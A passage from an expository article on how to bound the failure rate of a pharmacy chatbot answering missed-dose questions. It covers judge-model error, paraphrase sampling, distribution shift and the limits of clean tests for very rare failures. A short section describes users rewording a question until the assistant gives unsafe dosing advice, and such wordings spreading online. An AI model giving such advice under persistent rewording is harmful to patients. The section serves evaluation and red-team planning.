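There is some direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it reads. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each judge's score was *Youden's J*, Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. In mathematics, one judge scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. The other judge scored 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. J combines both kinds of error, so these figures don't show whether the judges missed more wrong answers or raised more false alarms. They are still a good reason not to measure sensitivity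 on another model's failures and assume it is the same for the model being tested.

The pharmacy can reduce the risk by listing the kinds of failure it can think of and collecting 59 examples of each. If the judge catches every example, the pharmacy can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% for every listed kind. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason that it could test 50 medicines each at the full 5% level.

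Running more trials doesn't test for a kind of failure that nobody listed. Ammann and colleagues conclude that a tester can bound very low failure rates even with imperfect detection, but can't always make the confidence in that bound as high as desired without very strong assumptions about the detector. If there is a 2% chance that the judge can't detect any of the assistant's remaining failures, that chance is still 2% after a million clean trials.

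### Correcting the count

Statisticians have also tried to avoid the reading altogether, by calculating the failure rate from the flag rate. Solving the equation for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 and used in disease surveys:

p = (flag rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the formula subtracts the 1% false-alarm rate from the 1.089% flag rate and divides the result by 0.89, which gives the correct answer, 0.1%.

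A real test only estimates the flag rate. With 3,000 outputs, the number of flags has a standard deviation of nearly six, while the failures contribute only about three flags. The estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, twice the true rate, and is negative nearly 30% of the time. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common in disease surveys too. They also object that the formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known exactly.

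This second problem is severe when the failure rate is near zero. If the judge's specificity is really 99.1% but the tester uses 99%, the estimated failure rate of an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time will average slightly below zero. Measuring specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 acceptable answers labelled by people. With the same effort, the pharmacist could read every answer in the clean test three times.

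*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. It also shows when a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure the judge than to measure the failure rate directly. By its formula, using a judge with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if the failure rate is above about 1%, even when the judge's labels are free and unlimited.

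In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for the kind of claim the pharmacy wants to make. They convert the threshold on failures, here 0.1%, into a threshold on flags, here 1.089%. The system passes if its flag rate is below the new threshold by a margin that covers chance variation in the flags and in the estimates of the judge's accuracy. They also derive a condition under which this test is more likely to pass a good system than a test that uses human labels alone. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and the assistant's failure rate is at the pharmacy's threshold, the judge's specificity must be above about 99.93% to meet that condition.

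Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a threshold of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 outputs contains no failures 90% of the time, and without failures the judge's sensitivity can't be estimated. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

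*Prediction-powered inference* takes a different approach and doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a small random sample of the test outputs, and the judge labels everything. The estimate is the judge's flag rate on the large set, plus the average difference between the human and judge labels on the small one. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

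estimate = human failure rate + λ · (judge's flag rate on the large set − judge's flag rate on the small set)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to minimize the variance of its estimate. When the judge is weak, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ stayed reliable with weak judges, while Rogan–Gladen estimates became unstable.

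PPI++ is therefore safer, but it saves little work when failures are rare. This is the most that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity can reduce the variance, given unlimited judge labels:

| True failure rate | Largest reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

When one output in ten fails, most of the outputs the judge flags are real failures, so its labels can replace many human labels. At the pharmacy's threshold, almost all the variation in flags comes from false alarms.

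The methods also need different human labels. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the test, so the pharmacy couldn't add known failures to that sample. Rogan–Gladen allows added failures, provided the judge is equally accurate on the labelled sample and the test. Having a person confirm the flags is more useful to the pharmacy than either method, because it removes the false alarms instead of estimating how many there were.

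### Scoring that reacts to the wording

A judge that misreads one style of answer can inflate the intraclass correlation. Suppose a rule flags any answer containing "take 2 tonight". A patient who asks "Forgot my pill last night, take 2 tonight?" may get the safe reply "No, don't take 2 tonight", which the rule wrongly flags. Other wordings of the question rarely prompt that phrase, so the false alarms are concentrated on one paraphrase.

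*Flaw or Artifact?* measured how large such effects can be by testing seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional scoring method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read Gemma-2's written answers and compared them with the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, however, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model judge's.

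Some of the sensitivity was real. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that the model got 27% of the questions right under some of the 12 versions and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 48%.

However, a model judge also has instructions, and *Flaw or Artifact?* didn't vary their wording. Messing did, and the changes affected the judges differently. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this wording across 12 datasets, using five models as judges. For each judging task, they used the original instructions and four paraphrases, and had people confirm that the versions meant much the same thing. They set the temperature almost to zero to keep sampling noise low.

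Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same instructions gave a kappa of 0.89. Ten human annotators working from the different wordings reached 0.80. For the model judges, rewording the instructions lowered agreement to 0.40 on average in the breakdown by task and model, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ordinary sampling can lower agreement just as much. With unchanged instructions and a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39.

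The effect on the models' rankings varied by task. When the judges marked answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, but none changed on one set of dialogues.

Yes-or-no verdicts, which the pharmacy needs, looked more stable by one measure. The original instructions gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. But kappa for these tasks averaged only 0.26 to 0.39. Agreement can be high while kappa is low when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two wordings each flag 1% of outputs and only a quarter of those flags coincide, they agree on 98.5% of outputs, but kappa is 0.24. For a test with a threshold of 0.1%, the disagreements about the few flagged outputs matter more than the overall agreement.

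A measured sensitivity therefore applies to a judge with a particular set of instructions, and the pharmacy should fix those instructions before the test. Rewording them after seeing the results gives the assistant another chance to pass.

Subasic and colleagues recommend collecting verdicts from several wordings and accepting the one that more than half of them support. This brought the scores closer to human ratings on three datasets, though part of the gain may come from leaving out cases without a majority. For the pharmacy, a majority vote could discard the only correct verdict on a subtle failure. The pharmacy would do better to send an answer to the pharmacist if any of the five wordings flags it. If each wording falsely flags 1% of acceptable answers, this rule produces at most about 150 false alarms in 3,000 outputs, and it catches at least as many failures as the best single wording.

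## Do the sampled paraphrases represent what users write?

Every bound so far applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the paraphrases. If a language model wrote the 2,995 paraphrases in a clean test, the pharmacy has shown that the assistant fails on fewer than one in a thousand messages of the kind that this model writes. Patients experience the average over the usage distribution. Writing D for the test distribution and U for the usage distribution,

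p_test = Σ D(x) · q(x)

p_usage = Σ U(x) · q(x)

Each wording has the same failure probability q(x) in both sums, and only the weights differ. A larger test gives a tighter bound on p_test but does not narrow the gap between the two rates.

Testers of conventional software also need to know how often users supply each input. In the early 1990s, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories called a list of a program's operations, with the probability that users request each one, an *operational profile*. Engineers could list the operations of a telephone exchange and count how often each occurred, but nobody can list all the ways of asking about a missed tablet, so the pharmacy has to sample from its profile or imitate it.

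### How far apart can the two rates be?

The *total variation distance* r is the largest difference between the probabilities that U and D give to any set of wordings. It equals half the sum of |U(x) − D(x)| over all wordings. To see what it does to a bound, subtract the two rates:

p_usage − p_test = Σ (U(x) − D(x)) · q(x)

Wordings that are rarer in use than in the test can only lower this sum. For the others, q(x) is at most 1, and their excess probabilities add up to r. Therefore

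p_usage ≤ p_test + r

With a test bound of 0.1% and r = 2%, the pharmacy can claim only that patients see a failure rate below 2.1%. The actual rate can be close to that limit. For example, if 2% of patients write in Polish, the test contains no Polish, and the assistant always gets Polish questions wrong, patients see a failure rate of at least 2%. Running more trials in English would not reveal these failures. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% this way, the pharmacy needs r to be below 0.1%.

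Wang and colleagues prove the same inequality for ER-AUDIT, stated for successes. If the audit gives a lower bound L on the share of non-degraded paraphrases, that share is at least L − r under any distribution within distance r of the audited one. Their paraphrases came from two language models, and the result holds for any mixture of the two, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right proportions. At r = 2%, the highest bound their audit could give falls from 97.0% to 95.0%.

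A different bound uses ratios. If no wording is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, then U(x) ≤ W · D(x) for every x, and summing over wordings gives

p_usage ≤ W · p_test

With W = 5, a test bound of 0.1% supports a claim of 0.5% for patients. A larger test does help here. To claim 0.1%, the pharmacy would have to bound p_test at 0.02%, which takes 14,978 clean trials.

Which bound is better depends on how the distributions differ:

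| Difference between use and test | r | Bound using r | W | Bound using W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of patients write in Polish, and the test has no Polish | 2% | 2.1% | infinite | none |
| 95% of patients write casually, but only half the test messages are casual | 45% | 45.1% | 1.9 | 0.19% |

The table assumes that, within each language or style, wordings have the same relative frequencies in use as in the test. The distance r accounts for a small group that the test missed, and W accounts for a test that includes everything but in the wrong proportions. Real tests probably have both faults. If u is the share of usage that the test could never have produced, and W applies to the rest, then p_usage is at most W · p_test + u.

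### Why the test can't supply r or W

The test records how the assistant answered wordings from D. Its 3,000 results would be the same however patients write, so they contain no information about U. Wang and colleagues say that their audit doesn't estimate r, and they list the difficulty of finding it as a major limitation of the method.

A sample of real messages is of limited help in measuring r. Two batches of 3,000 messages from the same patients would share few exact wordings, so comparing wordings would put r near 100% even though it is zero. The pharmacy can instead look for a property that separates real messages from test messages. If 10% of patients' messages contain a typing error and none of the test paraphrases do, r is at least 10%. A program trained to tell the two kinds of message apart can detect less obvious properties. If it classifies 70% of real messages and 20% of test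 messages as real, r is at least 50%, apart from sampling error.

These comparisons give only a lower limit on r, and the pharmacy needs an upper limit. If the program can't tell the messages apart, the distributions may be close, or the program may be poor at distinguishing them. An upper limit on W is even harder to find, because W depends on the wording that the test under-represents most, which may not be in either sample.

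### Where the paraphrases come from

Logged requests are the only source that draws from actual usage. For an assistant already in service, the test set could be a random sample of last month's missed-dose messages, although Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Say It Another Way* that privacy limits access to such data. If the pharmacy has a model rewrite each message to remove personal details, the sample becomes partly model-written. A new product has no log, and an old product's log may not match what people will type into the new one. The tester also has to find the missed-dose questions among all the other messages. A search for "missed dose" would overlook "didnt have my tabs yest", and the assistant may also misinterpret the wordings that the search misses.

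Templates are the opposite case. A tester who writes "I forgot my tablet [time]. Should I take [number] [time]?" and fills in the gaps at random knows D exactly. But few patients write in that pattern, so most of U lies outside the test, and u is close to 100%.

People can also write the paraphrases, which brings in several writers' habits. But a pharmacist imagining a worried patient may not write as a real patient would, and someone paid to write clear questions will probably write clearer ones than users do. Typing errors are easy to add by program, but the tester has to decide how many. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typing errors per question, the accuracy of two large open-weight models fell almost steadily. A test will therefore probably understate the problem if it adds fewer errors than users make, and overstate it if it adds more.

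Most testers use a language model to write the paraphrases because it is cheap. Research on *user simulators*, models that play the user in a conversation, provides some evidence about how well models imitate people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users of a chatbot. They took 5,000 logged conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator hold its own conversations with the original users' goals. Another model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If a simulator behaved like the real users, its conversations would fall into the clusters in the same proportions as theirs.

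The mismatch, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions), was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing between two groups of real users with similar goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model that imitated users best on both tasks, scored 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. A small model trained to imitate users reached 0.411 on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The simulators were fairly close to real users in what they asked for and what background they gave. They differed more in communication style, which includes tone, length, formatting and politeness and accounts for most of the variation between paraphrases of one intent.

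These divergences describe whole conversations rather than wordings of a single question, and they are not values of r. They also depend on what the researchers compare. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw text instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary and subject matter. A pharmacy that checks its paraphrases with a general text-similarity score could be misled in the same way.

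Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. The tested systems succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

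### Typing errors against paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues provide a direct comparison of different kinds of rewording. Besides splitting the variance of the results, they measured how much accuracy each change cost on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and programs made the mechanical changes. The losses for two commercial models, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
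|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Common short words left out | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Quotation marks added at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Emotional phrase added | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Paraphrase with different words | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| Paraphrase with different sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.07 | 4.55 |

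Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.64% and GPT-5 73.97% on the original questions. Newer models have replaced both, and the typing errors were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one. Still, a tester who used only model-written paraphrases would have found that wording barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's score, when misspelled or carelessly spaced questions lowered it by four to six points.

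The six open-weight models mostly resembled Claude Opus 4.5. Without worked examples, they lost at most 1.2 points on average, even on their worst kind of paraphrase, and two of them scored higher on all three kinds than on the original questions.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for these mild effects. Models may be more robust to free rewording than to damaged text. Or the questions may be easier when a model writes the paraphrases, either because the language becomes more standard and less varied or because models do better on text written by models. If the first explanation is right, the mild result should carry over to pharmacy patients who express themselves differently, but if the second is right, the result is weak evidence about patients' questions.

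GPT-5 is the exception, losing about five points on paraphrases. A preference for familiar text can't explain that, since GPT-4o comes from the same company and its style should have suited GPT-5 at least as well as it suited Claude. The loss may have little to do with paraphrasing. GPT-5 also lost 3.68 points when only some spaces around punctuation changed, so it may have been sensitive to almost any edit. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning to save computation. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's worst kind of paraphrase.

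To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test one system on the same questions reworded by people and by models. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which models did consistently worse on human-written rewordings of their instructions. That fits the idea that model-written paraphrases are too easy, but Sun and colleagues tested older models and reworded the instructions, not the questions.

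The choice of paraphraser can matter as much as the choice of system. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, reworded the instructions given to robot-control models. Their paraphrases lowered the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, by 10.4 percentage points on one set of tasks. Another research group's paraphrases had lowered it by about 33 points on the same tasks, although both sets of paraphrases in principle kept the task the same. Li and colleagues had told their paraphraser to preserve every reference to an object, while the other group attributed most of its drop to different names for the objects.

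### What a meaning filter removes

Testers usually filter out rewordings that change the correct answer. The filter can make mistakes in both directions.

If the sample includes messages with a different meaning, some trials test the wrong intent. Li and colleagues used a model to check that their paraphrases were equivalent. One of the researchers read 240 that had passed and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. Mechanical edits seem safer. Romanou and colleagues had a model check 2,400 questions with typing errors, missing words, or words split or joined. It found only five in which the change had damaged essential information, for example by breaking up "greater than". Neither figure is precise, because Li and colleagues relied on a single reader, and Romanou and colleagues used a model whose labels matched people's 94% of the time.

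In the pharmacy example, a paraphrase with the wrong intent usually asks an easier question. "Where should I store my tablets?" will never elicit advice to double a dose. If 32% of the 2,995 trials were like that, only about 2,037 would test the missed-dose question, and finding no failures would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

The opposite mistake is to drop valid wordings because they look odd. Chataigner and colleagues had two language models reword test questions in five specified ways, then automatically filtered the results by whether the model had followed the instruction, kept the meaning and produced realistic text. To check realism, they compared the probabilities a language model assigned to the paraphrase and the original. Of the paraphrases that human labellers judged valid, the filter kept about 90% of those that changed prepositions, synonyms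 or formality, but only 76% of those in African American English and 72% of those that switched between active and passive voice. None of the labellers had formal expertise in African American English, so the 76% is uncertain. When no paraphrase of a question passed, the researchers used the original sentence, which moved the test back towards standard English.

This is worrying because the filter may be removing the wordings that cause failures. If one language model assigns a message a low probability, another plausibly handles it badly. Suppose a filter drops 5% of valid wordings, and the assistant fails once in 10,000 outputs on the remaining wordings and once in 25 on the dropped ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.21%, twice the pharmacy's threshold, but it still has a 74% chance of passing the clean test. In the earlier bound, such a filter makes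 r equal to h, the share of valid wordings it drops, which is 5% here.

Some of the wording that users write is lost before any filter runs. Wang and colleagues instructed their paraphrasers to write naturally, avoid awkward wording and correct clear language errors, so their test distribution should contain few of the typing errors that hurt models most in Romanou and colleagues' experiments. Lunardi and colleagues report leaving out 31 of 53,966 questions because their paraphraser refused them, usually for explicit language. Patients who swear at the assistant still need the right advice, and although the omitted 0.06% or so is negligible for a benchmark average, it is more than half of the failure rate that the pharmacy would accept.

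The remedy is to remove a paraphrase only if it changes the correct answer, and to have a person decide the doubtful cases. A misspelled, rude or rambling message should stay in the test if a pharmacist would give it the same answer as the original question.

### Getting the proportions right

If the pharmacy knows how usage differs from its test, it can reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in actual use. It counts each failure as w(x) = U(x)/D(x) and each pass as zero, then averages over all the results. In practice, the tester knows this ratio only for broad groups of messages, such as casual and formal ones.

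Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few results with large weights dominate it. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 95% of patients write casually but only half of the 3,000 test messages are casual, each casual message gets a weight of 1.9 and each formal one a weight of 0.1. The weighted test is then about as precise as one with 1,657 equally weighted trials.

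This formula is unsafe for a clean test. Suppose 10% of patients write in Polish but only 1% of test messages do, about 30 out of 3,000. The effective sample size is 1,650, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.18%. An assistant that fails on 5% of Polish messages and never in English has a failure rate of 0.5% in use, but it has a 22% chance of a clean test because the test contains so little Polish. The bound that uses W is safe. No message is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, so the upper bound on the failure rate in use is ten times the test's upper bound of 0.1%, or 1.0%.

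*Stratified sampling* avoids the problem by fixing the size of each group in advance. The pharmacy draws 2,700 English messages and 300 Polish ones, in proportion to use. For any given overall failure rate, this sample is no more likely to show zero failures than 3,000 messages drawn at random from all use, so the 0.1% bound holds for patients overall.

The 300 clean results for Polish speakers don't show that the failure rate for that group on its own is below 0.1%, because it could still be nearly 1.0%. To claim that the rate is below 0.1% in every language group, a tester needs 2,995 clean trials in each language. As with the 50 medicines, that claim needs no correction for multiple tests.

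The same applies to dialect and *register* (degree of formality). Chataigner and colleagues found that rewording changed Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on questions about social bias by only 0.12%, but formal rewording raised it by 1.92% and substituting synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by almost 12%. Some of the largest swings come from small groups of questions and may be partly chance, but an average near zero can still hide effects in opposite directions.

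Stratifying corrects the proportions between groups, but it doesn't make the wordings within each group representative. If a model writes all 300 Polish messages in flawless Polish, the test doesn't measure performance on messages from Polish speakers who leave out the accents.

The pharmacy could also make usage resemble the test. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The guarantee can fail if users word their questions differently from the sample questions used to set up the method. The proposed solution is to pass every question through the same paraphraser, during both setup and use. This restores the guarantee if the paraphraser is "distributionally closed", meaning it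 produces the same distribution of wordings from the original question as from one of its paraphrases.

A pharmacy assistant built this way would reword each patient's message before answering it. If the paraphraser met the condition for everything patients write, the assistant would receive the same distribution of wordings in use as in the test, and r would be zero. Real paraphrasers won't meet the condition exactly. Xin and colleagues show that a total variation distance limits how much this weakens the guarantee, and in their experiments the guarantee held approximately even when only the later questions were reworded. An approximate guarantee may not be good enough at a threshold of 0.1%. The paraphraser can also misread a garbled message, and those mistakes count toward the assistant's failure rate.

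### Usage that the test never covered

The share u, the part of usage that the test could not have produced, matters most because no reweighting can recover it. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives a way to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If n random messages fall into various types, and N₁ of those types occur exactly once, the share of future messages that belong to types not yet seen is about

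N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one message from the sample at random. Its type is missing from the remaining messages exactly when that type occurred once in the sample, which has probability N₁/n. A new message is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the probability that its type is missing from the sample is about N₁/n.

For instance, the pharmacy might sort 1,000 logged messages by language, register, spelling quality, and whether the patient suggests an answer. If six of the resulting types occur only once, about 0.6% of usage, six times the threshold, belongs to types that don't appear in the log. A test built to cover every type in the log would still miss that share.

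The result depends on how finely the tester divides messages into types. If every exact wording is its own type, nearly all types occur once, and the formula correctly estimates that nearly all future messages will be new. That is harmless when the test draws at random from real messages, but not when the tester builds it from templates or a fixed list. With very broad types, the estimate can fall to zero even though the test has missed important differences within a type.

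N₁/n is only an estimate. To get an upper bound, the pharmacy can collect fresh messages and count how many belong to types that its test doesn't cover. If none of 2,995 messages do, u is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a pharmacy with 2,995 fresh messages about missed doses would do better to send them to the assistant, since a result with no failures would bound the usage rate directly.

### Is a harsh test conservative?

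A tester without good usage data might reply that the test is deliberately harder than real use, so an assistant that passes on misspelled, rambling and aggressive messages should do at least as well on ordinary ones.

This is true under a condition that can be stated exactly. Take the wordings that are more common in the test than in use, and let q_over be their average failure probability, weighting each by how much the test over-represents it. Let q_under be the corresponding average for wordings that the test under-represents. Then

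p_test − p_usage = r · (q_over − q_under)

The harsh test is conservative if the over-represented wordings fail more often. Whether they do depends on the assistant, not on how difficult the messages look to the tester. An assistant may answer a garbled message by asking what the patient meant or advising them to call the pharmacy, and either answer passes. The same assistant might agree with a polite, well-spelled patient who writes, "I'll just take two tonight to make up for it, is that right?" A test full of garbled messages would then be easier than real use.

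The ranking of difficulty also varies between models. In Romanou and colleagues' results, extra spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than typing errors did, while typing errors hurt GPT-5 more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.46 points higher with blank spaces before and after the question. The pharmacy could check the condition by comparing failure rates on harsh and ordinary messages, but an assistant good enough to pass will produce too few failures for a useful comparison.

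The test needs no such assumption if half its messages come at random from real usage and the other half are harsh. Every real wording is then at least half as likely in the test as in use, so W is at most 2, and 2,995 trials without a failure show that the failure rate in use is below 0.2%. The harsh half doesn't improve this bound, because the 1,500 or so real messages would give nearly the same one by themselves, but it helps find failures that the developer can repair.

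Testing on harsh messages also makes false rejection more likely. An assistant that fails on 0.01% of ordinary messages fails a tenth as often as the pharmacy allows. But if it fails on 1% of harsh messages, it has almost no chance of handling 2,995 of them without a failure.

### Users who search for a failure

All these corrections assume that the distribution of users' wordings doesn't depend on the assistant's answers. But a patient who wants to take two tablets may keep rewording the question until the assistant agrees, without intending to attack the system. Each new wording depends on the earlier answers, and the search ends on one that makes the assistant fail. If such searches usually succeed, the failure rate for these patients is close to 100% per search, whatever the average over the test distribution.

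One user's successful search for a failing wording can also change what other users type. Suppose a wording has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the test, and the assistant always fails on it. If someone finds it and posts it on a forum, and it grows to 1% of all messages, then W is at least ten million and the usage rate is at least 1%. The test bound of 0.1% is still correct because the test distribution hasn't changed.

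A larger random sample can't protect against this, because the searcher seeks out wordings that random sampling almost never reaches. The pharmacy can hire people to search in the same way before release. The developer can fix any failures they find, but even if they find none, a more persistent patient might.

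## What does a clean test show when the target rate is very low?

Suppose the assistant answers a million missed-dose questions a year. A failure rate just below the pharmacy's threshold of 0.1% would produce nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a year, so a regulator might demand a rate below one in a million instead. At 95% confidence, the clean-test formula requires 2,995,731 independent trials without a failure. A pharmacist who took 30 seconds to read each answer would need about 25,000 hours, or 14 working years. A judge with a specificity of 99% would cut the reading to about 30,000 flagged answers, but the test would still need about three million independently drawn paraphrases.

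Tests approaching this size are practical for questions that a program can generate and mark. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on school mathematics problems made from templates, with an evaluation size of one million. Where a model had no failures on a template, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053%, or about five in a million, which matches a two-sided interval at 99% confidence. A one-sided 95% bound would be three in a million, so even a million clean trials would not satisfy the regulator.

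But a much smaller test can refute the claim. One failure in 3,000 trials gives a 95% *lower* confidence bound of 17 in a million on the failure rate.

### The limit in safety-critical software

Engineers who build computers for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

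Testing time is less of an obstacle for a language model than for a flight computer. A flight computer may receive ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 chances to fail. For a system that receives one input a day, Butler and Finelli calculate a test time of 1.3 years if each input takes a tenth of a second to run. The pharmacy assistant is closer to the second case, because each patient asks few questions and many copies can run at once. The remaining obstacle is getting enough wordings and labels.

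A developer can instead estimate the current failure rate from the history of repairs, using *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to the times between failures as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied one to a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. Most of these models also assume that repairs introduce no new faults, which is hard to defend when the repair is retraining a model.

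The best-known result in Littlewood and Strigini's paper concerns what a clean run implies about the future. They derived it for a system that runs continuously, but it is almost the same for separate trials. Start with the uniform prior. Picture p as a random number between 0 and 1, and draw another random number for each trial, which fails if its number is below p. All n trials pass exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, and this has probability 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, 2n trials all pass with probability 1/(2n + 1). Given n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is therefore

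(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is just over one half. After 3,000 clean trials, the pharmacy has only an even chance of getting through another 3,000. For the next m trials, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That comes to 95% for the next 157 answers, 9% for the next 30,000 and 0.3% for the next million.

This doesn't contradict the upper bound of 0.1%. A rate of 0.03%, for example, is well below the bound but still makes at least one failure in the next 3,000 trials more likely than not.

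The uniform prior is arguably far too pessimistic, since it implies an average failure rate of 50% before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini call their own prior unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero, raises the chance of passing as many trials again from 50% to 71%, but the chance of passing the next 30,000 trials is still only 30%.

A strong enough prior leads to a strong conclusion, but then the test contributes very little. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who watches a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million. Before the test, one prior that allows this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and another gave it 49.9%.

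### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Wald's sequential test uses the *likelihood ratio*, which here is the probability of the results at the higher of two failure rates divided by their probability at the lower. Multiplying an observer's earlier odds of the higher rate against the lower by this ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio separates the test's contribution from what the observer believed beforehand.

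Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint whose author works for a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, applies the ratio to safety benchmarks. For n independent trials without a failure, and a choice between a rate p and a lower rate rp, it is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the odds of a 0.1% failure rate against a 0.05% rate are multiplied by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

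For small p, the ratio is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). Halving the odds between a rate and half that rate therefore takes about 1.39/p clean trials. With a budget of 100,000 trials, it is impossible for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. The formula gives these factors for clean tests of three sizes:

| Higher rate p, compared with p/2 | 520 trials | 3,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
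| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.007 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 0.0001% | 0.9997 | 0.9985 | 0.95 |

Comparing p with something other than half of p wouldn't help much. Even if the alternative is an assistant that never fails, the boundary for 100,000 trials only drops from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000.

Halving the odds is also a weak standard. Kaur derives a stricter one by weighing the harm of an unsafe release against that of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers the unsafe release 100 times as harmful needs the odds to fall to one in 100. That takes 9,203 clean trials when p is 0.1% and 92,096 when it is 0.01%.

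Kaur argues in the preprint that clean tests are good evidence about common failures, and that with 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is fewer than expected. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence. When failures are very rare, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged.

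### Independence and scoring

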